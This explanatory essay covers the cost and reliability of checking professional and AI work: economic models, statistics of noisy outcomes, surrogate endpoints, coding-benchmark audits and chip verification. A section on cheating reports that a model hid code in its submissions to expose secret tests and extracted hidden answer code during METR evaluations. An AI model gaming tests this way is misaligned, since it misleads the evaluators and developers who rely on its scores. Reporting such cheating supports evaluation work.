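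They consider using AI to check AI, which would become cheaper as computing power grew, but reject it as a solution because the checker may share the blind spots of the model it checks. They represent this risk with a penalty that they assume is large, so their conclusion depends on how often models make the same mistakes, which researchers can measure. If Cunningham is right that models will make many internal checks easier, the gap will be much smaller for a tax return than for a medical treatment.

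The effect of lost experience on verification costs also depends on the assumption of a fixed wage. In an extension, Catalini and colleagues let experts' pay rise faster than their experience. If doubling an expert's experience halves the checking time but quadruples the wage, each check costs twice as much. Taken literally, this would make verification cheaper as a profession lost experience, whereas with a fixed wage it becomes more expensive. Scarcity could push wages back up, but the simplified model doesn't determine wages.

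Catalini and colleagues describe a "codifier's curse" that applies directly to experts who work for AI developers. When a lawyer corrects a model's contract, developers can use the correction to train a model that needs less correcting. Refusing the work doesn't help much, because another lawyer with similar knowledge can accept it. The paper presents this as a remark outside its core model, so it doesn't prove how quickly this would happen. The argument also assumes that the correction captures what the lawyer knows, but a model may learn from an edited clause what to write without learning why this particular client needed it.

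Unlike in the credence-goods models, liability here serves to raise the budget for verification, because a firm that must pay for failures will spend more to prevent them. Catalini expects taking on this liability to become a business in itself. He told Murray, in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, that the companies able to understand and underwrite the risks would be the ones to profit.

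### When ordinary work supplies the training data

Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, leave out the cost of checking and concentrate on data. In their model, every unit of work adds a unit of data about that task, whether a person or a machine did it. A machine's productivity at the task is

f · D^η,

where D is the accumulated data, f is how useful the data are, and η is a number between 0 and 1 that produces diminishing returns. With η = 0.2, which they use in their simulations, doubling the data raises productivity by about 15%. Firms automate a task once a machine can do it more cheaply than a person.

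Farboodi and colleagues suggest that f may also represent how quickly a task generates data, and that easily verified tasks may generate it faster. A programmer's work would then have a higher f than a policy adviser's.

They first assume that data from one task are no use for any other. The outcome then depends on σ, which measures how easily the economy can substitute one kind of work for another. If σ is no greater than 1/η, which is 5 in the simulations, machines eventually take over almost everything. The economy can't do without the tasks that machines are bad at, so people keep doing them and producing data that machines learn from. Wages eventually stop growing. If σ is above 5 and tasks differ enough in how useful their data are, the economy concentrates on what machines already do well. Automation then remains incomplete and wages keep rising.

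Spillovers change this result. If data from each task can help every other task, directly or through a chain of related ones, the economy approaches full automation whatever the value of σ. For example, skills a model learned from programming might help with legal work, though Farboodi and colleagues say researchers still dispute how far such transfer goes.

Full automation can take a very long time even when it is inevitable. Without spillovers or growth in the stock of machines, the share of tasks that people perform eventually shrinks in proportion to t^(−η/(1−η)), where t is time. For η = 0.2 the exponent is −1/4, so the human share halves each time the total elapsed time grows about 16-fold. The early stages can be much faster. People keep the remaining tasks because machines would cost more, even if machines could do the work.

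Farboodi and colleagues derive these long-run results from an assumed link between data and productivity. They base the link on research showing that a language model's prediction errors fall in a regular way as its training data grow. They then assume that economic productivity rises as those errors fall, which they call a "substantial" assumption. They also assume that f is above zero for every task and that enough data can raise a machine's productivity without limit. These assumptions exclude work where a model can learn nothing about success from the records, such as policy memos whose results nobody ever finds out.

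In their model, Farboodi and colleagues treat the current practice of paying lawyers, doctors and bankers to label data as a "cold start". They expect it to end once machines can do the work well enough for ordinary production to supply the data. In a footnote, they allow for a minimum amount of data, below which a machine can't do the task at all. This minimum is (C/f)^(1/η), where C is a fixed hurdle for the task and f is how useful its data are. With η = 0.2, the exponent is 5, so a task whose data are half as useful needs 32 times as much data before automation can begin. The cold start could therefore last a long time in professions with slow or disputed outcomes.

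## The statistics of delayed and noisy outcomes

Even a profession that records every result may produce too few for anyone to learn much. Luck affects most professional outcomes, and it takes many cases to distinguish a small amount of skill from luck.

### How many cases reveal skill

Suppose a lawyer wins 55% of her trials, in cases where an average lawyer would win 50%. A client wants to use her record to test whether she differs from the average. Statisticians usually require that such a test wrongly flag an average lawyer no more than 5% of the time (the significance level) and detect the real difference at least 80% of the time (the power).

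Over n trials, an average lawyer's win rate varies around 50% with a standard deviation of 0.5/√n. To meet the first standard, the client must ignore any win rate within 1.96 standard deviations of 50%. To meet the second, the better lawyer's expected 55% has to lie another 0.84 standard deviations beyond that limit. The gap of 0.05 must therefore equal 2.8 standard deviations:

0.05 = (1.96 + 0.84) × 0.5/√n

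This gives √n = 28, so n = 784. At ten trials a year, the lawyer would need 78 years. Over a 30-year career of 300 trials, she would have only about a 40% chance of passing the test. The small number of trials is a much bigger obstacle than the delay in verdicts. Waiting two years for each verdict would add only two years to the total, because she can work on several cases at once.

A computer that takes one second per test could check 784 programs in about 13 minutes. A programmer who wrote ten small programs a day would need 78 working days to produce them, but a model can write many at once. The number of cases rises with the inverse square of the gap, so halving the gap quadruples it:

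| True success rate, compared with 50% | Cases needed (approximate) | One-second tests | Ten trials a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 19,600 | 5.4 hours | 1,960 years |
| 55% | 784 | 13 minutes | 78 years |
| 60% | 196 | 3 minutes | 20 years |
| 75% | 30 | 30 seconds | 3 years |

Comparing two lawyers takes about 1,570 trials each, because luck affects both records. These figures assume that cases are independent and equally difficult. In practice, a good lawyer may attract harder cases, and many disputes settle before a verdict. Investors face a similar problem when they try to judge skill from returns.

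### What one result can teach

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If work passes with probability p, one pass-or-fail result carries an average of

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This reaches its maximum of one bit at p = 0.5. When success is only 1% likely, the two terms come to 0.066 and 0.014, a total of about 0.08 bits, because nearly every result is the failure that the learner expected. A model that makes 16 attempts at such a problem will fail all of them 85% of the time, which leaves it no successes to learn from.

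Much of the information in a result may also be about luck rather than skill. If a client thinks a lawyer's chance of winning each case is equally likely to be 50% or 55%, one verdict provides only about 0.0018 bits of information about which figure is correct.

An expert's comment can contain far more information than a single result. Suppose a senior lawyer reads a losing brief and identifies which of 64 equally likely paragraphs contains the fatal mistake. The comment provides six bits of information, but only if the lawyer is right. Matching that would take at least six results from a task with a 50% success rate, or about 75 from a task with a 1% success rate.

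### Which decision deserves the credit

A trial lawyer makes hundreds of decisions about witnesses, documents and questions, then receives one verdict. Working out which decisions caused the verdict is called the credit assignment problem. *Learning from Environmental Feedback* (2026) explains that a trainer who applies the final score to every step will reward useless steps in successful attempts and discourage useful steps in failed ones.

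The noise grows with the number of steps. Suppose the final score is the sum of T independent decisions, each adding a random amount with a variance of 1. The variance of the score is then T. To detect, by the same two standards, that one way of making the first decision is worth half a point more than another, a trainer needs

2 × 2.8² × T / 0.5² ≈ 63T

attempts with each option. That means 63 attempts if there is only one decision and about 6,300 if there are 100, because the other 99 act as noise.

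The noise in real training depends on length but also, according to the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), on how the actions vary together, which attempts the model tends to make, and the baseline (the expected score that trainers subtract from the actual one).

The number of attempts needed can grow much faster when one mistake ruins the whole task. A model that gets each of 50 steps right 90% of the time will complete all 50 in only 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5% of attempts. *The Variance of Thought* (2026) derives exponential growth in the number of attempts needed to estimate the value of an early choice from final results, however the trainer samples them. It analyses bootstrapping as a remedy. The trainer judges each step by the estimated chance of success from the next step instead of waiting for the final result, which helps only if those estimates are accurate.

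Checking intermediate steps can reduce how much work the model has to do. If an expert checked the work every ten steps, and the model could restart from the last correct point, it would pass each stage 35% of the time. It would need about 14 ten-step attempts on average to finish all five stages, instead of 194 attempts at the full task.

Experiments also show training becoming unstable on long tasks. *Learning from Own Solutions* (2026) tested REINFORCE++, a training method that does well on short mathematics and coding tasks. On AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps, its score fell from 0.175 after 40 training steps to 0.035 after 101. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, its score fell from 0.327 before training to zero. The paper attributes the collapse to growing variance, though a collapse alone doesn't establish the cause. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) describes one mechanism,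 in which training reacts especially strongly to rare actions and so amplifies the noise in their scores.

Rewards for intermediate steps can be noisy too. *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* (2026) found that they can harm training when a rare action happens to precede a success and gets too much credit. With a correction for this, a small model's success rate was higher than with an earlier step-level method, by 5.2 percentage points on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, and by 7.3 on WebShop. *AdaStep* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reduces a step's apparent contribution when most of the variation in results comes from later events. For example, a step that seems to add 10 points would count for 2 if only a fifth of the variation were due to the choice made there. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mixes credit for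 the step with credit for the whole attempt, in proportions set by the model's uncertainty about its own response.

These methods make better use of final scores, but they were tested in simulations that can produce scores easily and let the model try again. A real court trial doesn't produce a verdict easily or allow another attempt. An experienced litigator could judge each step instead, but that would replace the verdict with an opinion about what would have helped.

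### Outcomes that nobody sees

Collecting more results doesn't help if the professional's own decisions determine which results exist, which is known as the selective labels problem. For example, *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) notes that a bank finds out whether an applicant would repay a loan only if it makes the loan.

Suppose 1,000 applicants fill in a form with identical details. A cautious loan officer interviews them and approves 200, of whom 20 default. The bank's records show a default rate of 10%. If 320 of the 800 rejected applicants would also have defaulted, the true rate for people with those details is 34%. A model trained on the records would learn the 10% figure and approve far too many people. According to *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), such a model estimates

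P(default | form, approved)

when the bank wants to know

P(default | form).

The interview makes the problem worse because the officer used information that isn't on the form. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that the data may then give only a range of possible answers. Without further assumptions, the overall default rate in the loan example could be anywhere from 2%, if every rejected applicant would have repaid, to 82%, if none would have.

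Comparing cautious and lenient professionals can reveal some of the missing outcomes. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) relies on organisations often assigning similar cases to different people almost at random. Suppose a more lenient officer sees a similar group of 1,000 and approves 600, of whom 120 default. If she approves everyone the cautious officer would have approved, the additional 400 borrowers account for 100 of the defaults, a rate of 25%. The bank still has no repayment data on the 400 applicants whom both officers would refuse. It could collect some by lending to a random sample of them, but would have to accept the losses as a cost of verification.

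The same problem affects judges, who can't observe whether a defendant they detained would have missed a court date if released, and doctors, who order confirmatory tests for only some patients. Researchers call the error caused by this selective testing "verification bias". *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) also lists child welfare, policing and financial auditing among the affected fields.

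### Early substitutes for a late outcome

When an outcome takes years to appear, researchers often look for an earlier measurement to use in its place, which they call a surrogate. A strong correlation with the outcome isn't enough. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed that a test for a treatment's effect on the surrogate should also be a valid test for an effect on the true outcome. The surrogate must help predict the outcome, and it must capture the treatment's whole effect:

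P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate)

Once researchers know a patient's surrogate results, knowing which treatment the patient received should not improve their prediction of the final outcome. A surrogate that works for one treatment can therefore fail for another. Prentice suggests that blood pressure might stand in for heart disease in comparisons of blood-pressure drugs, but probably not in comparisons of cholesterol-lowering drugs.

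A treatment can improve a surrogate and still make the outcome worse, as the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) showed. Heart attack survivors with frequent irregular heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly, and drugs could suppress those heartbeats. CAST first confirmed that a drug suppressed each patient's irregular heartbeats, then randomly assigned the patient to a drug or a placebo. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide (7.7%) died during an average follow-up of ten months, compared with 22 of the 725 on a placebo (3.0%). The drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats but raised the risk of death in some other way, which violates Prentice's condition.

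Several surrogates together may capture more of an effect than one. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines them into a prediction of the long-term outcome. It uses one dataset to estimate how a programme changes the early measurements and another to estimate how those measurements predict the outcome. For example, smaller classes might raise mathematics scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. If each mathematics point predicts a rise of 0.5 percentage points in the graduation rate, and each reading point a rise of 0.25, the estimated effect is 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.25 = 2.5 percentage points.

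The method requires three conditions. Comparisons between treated and untreated people must be fair, as in a randomised trial. The surrogates must satisfy Prentice's condition. And the relationship between surrogates and outcome must be the same in both datasets.

Athey and colleagues tested the index on a job programme in Riverside, California, for which they already had nine years of results. The programme had raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points over that time. The average gain in the first six quarters was 11.7 points, so anyone who assumed it would last would have overestimated the effect. The index combined early employment, earnings and welfare receipts, weighted by how well they predicted long-term employment in three other parts of California. With six quarters of data, it estimated a gain of 6.1 points, but with only one quarter it estimated 1.1. Researchers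 needed the full nine years of results to confirm that six quarters were enough for this programme. Athey and colleagues propose building a library of such tests so that later studies of similar programmes wouldn't have to wait for long-term results.

Researchers can't confirm Prentice's condition from the two datasets alone, because neither contains both the treatment and the final outcome. Hidden causes can also distort the prediction. On a streaming service, people with more free time might both watch more this week and stay subscribed longer. The service could then wrongly conclude that extra viewing makes people stay, and adopt a change that increases viewing but drives subscribers away. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) calls this reversal the surrogate paradox.

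Such reversals seem to be uncommon in online businesses. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, report on a workshop of 26 experts from online platforms and universities, who largely agreed that short-term and long-term effects usually point in the same direction. In one exception, Facebook removed several quality controls from its ranking of posts for a random group of users. Most measures of their activity were higher after a month, but their activity was lower after two years. The workshop's evidence also has a selection problem, because teams tend to stop experiments early when the effects are very large, so few of those experiments have long-term results.

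A surrogate with a good overall record can still produce many wrong decisions. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) reports that Netflix's index agreed with two-month results about 95% of the time. But about a fifth of the changes the index would have recommended had no significant benefit at two months, and it missed about a third of the changes that did. Two months is also short compared with the wait for outcomes in most litigation or policy.

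The US Food and Drug Administration can approve drugs for serious conditions on the basis of surrogate outcomes and require confirmatory trials afterwards. Of 102 such trials of cancer drugs in *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, 34 showed a significant change in overall survival. Some of the other drugs may still have helped patients, since a trial can be too small to detect longer survival, and 14 of the 35 trials that reported on quality of life found a significant result. But according to *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, nearly half of the uses approved this way between 1992 and 2020 had no completed confirmatory trial.

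Like other proxies, a surrogate becomes less reliable when people try to improve it. Sigerson and colleagues describe a platform on which activity after seven days had predicted activity after 60. A team could raise the first number by sending users a notification every seven days, without making them any more likely to stay. Training a model on a surrogate creates the same risk. Lawyers who check their precedents carefully might cite more of them and also win more often, but a model rewarded for the number of citations could add more without checking any. A developer would need results from cases argued with the model's briefs to know whether the number of citations still predicted wins.

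## Audits of automatic checks in programming and chip design

Programming has some of the cheapest and fastest automatic checks of any profession, because a computer can run the finished work. Most of these checks still cover only part of what matters. They miss the least in programming contests, where passing the tests is nearly the whole aim, and more in commercial software and chips.

### Programming contests

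On a contest site such as Codeforces, each problem describes an input, the required output, and limits on time and memory. A contestant submits a program, and an automatic judge runs it on inputs that the contestant can't see. The judge accepts the program only if it produces the right output every time and stays within the limits. Otherwise it returns a reason for the rejection. *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025) lists the main reasons as a wrong answer, a crash, or exceeding the time or memory limit. Some problems, such as finding any route through a maze, have many right answers. For these, the organisers also write a checker, a program that tests whether an answer meets the conditions.

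A finite set of tests can accept a wrong program. Suppose a contestant's program for identifying leap years returns "yes" for every year divisible by four. It is right about 2000, 2023 and 2024 but wrong about 1900, because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. The program fails for 3 years in every 400, so a test of 100 randomly chosen years would miss the mistake about 47% of the time (0.9925¹⁰⁰). Someone who knows the calendar rule would test 1900 straight away, so good tests depend on an expert's knowledge of likely mistakes.

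The original tests for CodeContests, a dataset DeepMind built for its AlphaCode system, often accepted incorrect programs. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) reports a false-positive rate of 62%, which DeepMind reduced to 4% by altering existing inputs to generate more tests and removing problems that still had too few. For many problems, the tests still accepted programs that were correct but too slow. The EvalPlus project (2023) similarly added tests to HumanEval, a popular set of 164 short programming exercises. With about 80 times as many tests, models' measured success rates fell by up to 28.9%.

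Other audits found tests that accepted wrong solutions and tests that rejected correct ones. *Codehacks* (2025) cites work by Liu and colleagues, who ran extra random tests on 541,552 accepted solutions to 939 problems from the contest site AtCoder. They found at least one wrongly accepted solution for 43.1% of the problems. The share of solutions that were wrong could be far smaller, because each problem had an average of 577 solutions. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found that the tests for 35 of 122 CodeContests problems rejected solutions that the dataset itself listed as correct. One cause was invalid test inputs, such as a zero where the problem had promised a positive number.

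*CodeContests+* (2025) measures both kinds of error by running 100 correct and 100 incorrect submissions for each problem. The true positive rate is the share of correct programs that the tests accept, and the true negative rate is the share of incorrect programs that they reject. Suppose these rates are 95% and 90%, and a model solves a hard problem in 10% of its attempts. Out of 1,000 attempts, the tests will accept 95 of the 100 correct programs and 90 of the 900 incorrect ones, so almost half of the accepted programs will be wrong. If the model solved an easier problem in half of its attempts, the tests would accept 475 correct programs and 50 incorrect ones, so fewer than 10% of the accepted programs would be wrong.

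The same tests are therefore less reliable on harder problems. This matters for training because a model gets the same reward for a wrong program that passes the tests as for a correct one. *CodeContests+* reports that better tests significantly improved training.

Codeforces has long let contestants audit each other's programs by "hacking" them, or submitting inputs that make them fail. *CodeHacker* (2026) automates the search for such inputs and tests it on 2,000 problems, half of which need a special checker. The researchers also had to refine the programs that screen out invalid inputs and the checkers that judge answers, because weak checkers had given false verdicts.

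AI has progressed rapidly despite imperfect tests. At the 2025 world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems within the five-hour limit, one more than the best student team. Such contests now leave little room to measure further improvement.

### Tests for production software

Developers usually submit each change to a program as a pull request, which colleagues review before merging it into the main version. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, turns old pull requests into tasks. A model receives the description of a problem from one of 12 open-source Python projects and has to fix the code. Its fix must pass the tests that came with the original human solution, which the model can't see, without breaking anything that worked before.

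OpenAI knew that some of these tests were unfair. In 2024, it had experienced engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, three per task, and published the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Many flaws remained. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit, of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any flaw they reported.

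The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details that the description didn't mention. One test looked for a function called "get_annotation", so it rejected any fix that gave the function another name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features beyond those described. For example, one task described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a pull request that had repaired three. Another 5.1% had other kinds of problems.

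These percentages imply that about 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%, have confirmed flaws. The true share could be higher, since the audit did not cover the other 362 tasks. But it is unlikely to be as high as 59.4%, because OpenAI chose tasks that its model kept failing. That choice also made it easier to find tests that reject correct work than tests that accept incorrect work.

Some models had also seen the answers, so they could pass flawed tests from memory rather than skill. OpenAI found that every frontier model it examined could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Its GPT-5.2 model solved 31 tasks that the auditors had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the description didn't mention, but the model's reasoning included information about the setting from the project's release notes.

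OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after a similar audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decisions, confirming 200 as broken (27.4% of the public tasks). In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task and judged 249 broken (34.1%). The engineers were more than twice as likely to name tests that checked too little as the main problem.

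The best models' pass rate on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 34.1% of the tasks are broken, only 65.9% are sound, so a model that passes 80.3% must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least 14.4% of the total. Some of those passes may still be good work, since a model can guess an unstated requirement, but no one can tell which from the score alone.

### What maintainers would accept

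Maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, require more of code than passing the project's tests. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), a study by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written each one.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human fixes that the projects had already merged, and would have accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so that a model with 34% of its fixes accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, acceptance rates averaged 24 percentage points below test scores, and maintainers would have turned down roughly half of the AI fixes that passed the tests. They rejected some for poor style, but others broke different parts of the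 program or failed to solve the problem.

Maintainers disagreed most about finishing touches. On average, they considered the human fixes about 90% ready, but they rejected almost a third of them. The models also got only one attempt, whereas human developers normally revise their work after getting comments. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and later models may do better.

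METR found little sign of tests rejecting good work. Maintainers reviewed fixes that had failed the tests on 27 tasks, and would have accepted a fix on only one of them. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's figure of 59.4%, but OpenAI picked tasks that a strong model kept failing and checked whether the tests could reject a valid fix, while METR checked whether they had actually done so.

METR's *Research Update* (2025), an earlier and smaller study, shows in more detail what tests can overlook. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects and passed the human-written tests 38% of the time. METR staff reviewed 15 of its fixes and found none ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed every test, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation and one did not work properly. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to finish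 each of these four, compared with an average of 1.3 hours to do a task from scratch.

### Passing by cheating

A model can also pass by attacking the verifier. In June 2026, METR tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested in the same setup (METR, 2026). In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

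The result depends almost entirely on how METR scores these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Outside the range METR can measure reliably |

METR does not consider any of these estimates robust. Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Excluding the cheating attempts removes all the data on several long tasks, which were already few. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only five of the 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more.

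METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. A program can confirm in seconds that the tests passed, but someone has to examine how the model passed them, and the wording of the instructions can affect what counts as forbidden. This audit costs far more than running the tests. The evaluation was not fully independent because OpenAI had to approve the text before publication, although METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

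### Output and use

Companies face a similar problem when they measure their own programmers. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer had announced a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. The average number of pull requests an active developer submitted each month more than doubled, from 21.2 before the announcement to 44.3 in April 2026.

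AI probably caused only part of this increase. He and colleagues estimated that AI use raised output by 46% when they compared developers with their own earlier output and with coworkers in the same month. Two methods that compared AI users only with coworkers who had not yet adopted AI gave average gains of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with practice. The size of the effect is also uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI.

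A target like this encourages people to neglect unmeasured work, as Holmström and Milgrom described. The developers don't seem to have inflated the count by splitting their work, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. But the share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automatic AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

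Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes afterwards, which is some evidence against a sudden fall in quality. But as He and colleagues point out, reversals are a coarse proxy that can miss defects and hard-to-maintain code. A company could also reverse fewer changes because fewer people are looking for problems.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing and managing code. They estimated that developers who adopted all three generations of AI tools (autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents) produced 17.3 times as many lines of code and 2.8 times as many commits (recorded sets of changes). But releases, the packaged versions that developers publish for users, rose by only 30%.

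Comparing the 180% rise in commits with the 30% rise in releases slightly exaggerates the gap. Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers did not estimate an effect on releases for autonomous agents, which can't release software directly. Without those agents, commits rose by about 140%, still far more than releases.

Demirer and colleagues explain the gap by the human work that remains, such as reviewing and launching software. In their model, each stage combines the previous stage's output with more human effort, and extra code is a poor substitute for that effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. If code (C) and human effort (H) matter equally and both start at 1, finished output is

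(½·C⁻³ + ½·H⁻³)^(−1/3).

If code and human effort are given equal weight, as an illustration, doubling the code without adding human effort raises output by 21%, and even an unlimited amount of code would raise it by only 26%. Cheaper code may therefore not produce much more finished software when people still have to check it.

A release is also a proxy, because the software may go unused. Demirer and colleagues found that developers were launching more new apps across four large marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen. The additional apps may be poor, or users may not have discovered them yet. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, and they also leave out software that companies build for internal use.

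### What tests miss

Software can pass every test and still be hard to maintain. For example, a programmer might copy a tax calculation into 12 places instead of writing it once. The program gives the right answers until the tax rate changes and someone updates only 11 of the copies. Reviewers can often recognise this kind of mistake, but its full effect appears only when somebody has to change the code.

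Security is difficult to test because ordinary tests use inputs the programmer expects, while an attacker searches for one the programmer overlooked. A login page might work for every customer in the tests and still let in anyone who types a database command in the name field. Automatic tools can find known weaknesses like this one, but a program that passes their checks may still have others.

Tests also can't show whether the programmer built software that solves the customer's problem. Suppose a clinic asks for software that sends patients a reminder the day before each appointment. The program may do this perfectly, but if most patients need three days to arrange time off work, missed appointments will hardly fall. The clinic would have to count missed appointments for several months to find this out, and the staff might still disagree about whether the software was worth its price.

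### A ladder of checks for chips

A software company can correct a mistake with an update, but a chip maker may have to manufacture the chip again. Engineers therefore check a design in several ways before and after production. The costs and delays below are rough and depend on the chip:

| Check | What it can establish | Cost | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule checks | The layout obeys the factory's limits, such as the minimum gap between wires | Mostly computer time | Minutes to hours |
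| Simulation | The design behaves correctly on the chosen inputs | Many computers, and engineers to write the tests | Minutes for one test, months for a whole project |
| Formal proof | A stated property holds for every possible input | Specialists' time | Minutes to days, and some proofs never finish |
| Fabrication | The physical chip works | Often millions of dollars | Several months |
| Use in the field | The chip keeps working for customers | Repairs, replacements and recalls | Years |

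Simulation has the same weakness as contest tests and is also slow. If a simulator runs 1,000 cycles a second and the finished chip will run a billion, one second of the chip's operation takes more than 11 days to simulate.

Intel's Pentium processor went on sale with a few entries missing from an internal table, which made some divisions slightly wrong. Intel estimated that the fault would affect one random division in nine billion, so a billion random tests would have had about an 89% chance of missing it. The mathematician Thomas Nicely noticed the fault in 1994, and Intel set aside $475 million to deal with it.

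A formal proof can cover every possible case, but only for the property that engineers write down. Suppose they prove that a traffic-light chip never shows green in both directions. A chip that always shows red would also satisfy this property, so they also have to prove that each light eventually turns green. Deciding which properties matter takes expertise, even if a computer finds the proofs.

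Despite these checks, the first manufactured version of a chip usually needs changes. Siemens EDA's *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* (2025) reports that only 14% of custom chip projects in its 2024 survey got the first version right, the lowest figure in more than twenty years. Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study*, with 604 participants, found a further decline. Verification took about half of project time, and most projects were behind schedule.

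Siemens sells verification tools, so it has an interest in showing that the problem is serious. Harry Foster, who wrote the 2024 study, notes that the 2024 and 2026 surveys used a different method to recruit participants than the 2007–2022 surveys did. Some of the long-term decline could therefore come from a different mix of respondents. A low success rate also doesn't prove that engineers have become worse at checking, because chips have become more complex.

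AI is already common in chip verification, but mostly for particular steps. According to Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification*, 82.8% of participants reported using it beyond trials, while only 9.0% described it as broadly integrated. The main uses include finding the causes of faults and writing tests. A developer could train a model on rule checks and simulations, which computers can repeat many times, but fabrication takes months and is far too slow for such training.

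### The dispute over AlphaChip

Experts can disagree about which chip design method works better even when they have physical chips and precise measurements. In 2021, Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues at Google described a system, later called AlphaChip, that learns where to place large blocks such as memory on a chip. They reported in *Nature* that in under six hours it produced layouts that matched or beat human experts' layouts on the main measures, including power use, speed and area.

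Calculating those measures requires many further design steps, which would be too slow to repeat for every training attempt. AlphaChip instead learned from a quick proxy that combined estimated wire length, how crowded the wire routes were, and how densely the parts filled the chip.

Cheng, Kahng and colleagues tested a version of the reinforcement learning method for chip layout in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023). They found that an older optimisation method and a commercial tool often produced better results. The quick proxy score used in training also correlated poorly with the final measures, so a layout with a better score would not necessarily make a better chip.

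Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that the test was unfair because the critics had not trained the system on other chips beforehand, had used much less computing power, and had tested it on older manufacturing technology. They also pointed out that Google had used AlphaChip's layouts in several generations of its own AI chips.

The two sides of the AlphaChip dispute rely on different evidence. Public tests let outsiders compare methods, but they can't show how well AlphaChip works with Google's training data and computing power. Its use in real chips shows that Google found the layouts good enough to manufacture, but not that another method would have done worse. A stronger test would run each method on the same modern designs with similar resources and compare the final measures. An independent test of this kind is hard to arrange because companies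 keep such designs confidential.

### Ratings on the three criteria

Experts help check work in programming contests, software maintenance and chip design, but at different points. Contest organisers do most of their checking in advance, when they write the tests. Software maintainers also have to review individual changes, and chip engineers have to decide what to simulate or prove before they pay for fabrication.

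| Work | Cost | Delay | Contestability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest programming | Very low per check, once experts have written good tests | Seconds | Low |
| Production software | Low for tests, moderate for human review | Minutes for tests, months or years for maintenance and usefulness | Low for test results, moderate for whether to merge a change |
| Chip design | Low for rule checks, very high for fabrication | Minutes to months, and years for failures in use | Low for whether a chip meets its specification, high for which design method is better |

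## Accuracy studies in radiology

Radiologists, like chip engineers, have several ways to check their work, and the more convincing ones usually cost more or take longer. To measure the accuracy of a radiologist or an AI system, researchers have to choose one of these checks as the reference standard, and the same system can look excellent or mediocre depending on which one they choose.

### From a biopsy to a single report

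The table lists the main reference standards, roughly from strongest to weakest. The costs and delays are approximate.

| Reference standard | What it can establish | Cost | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
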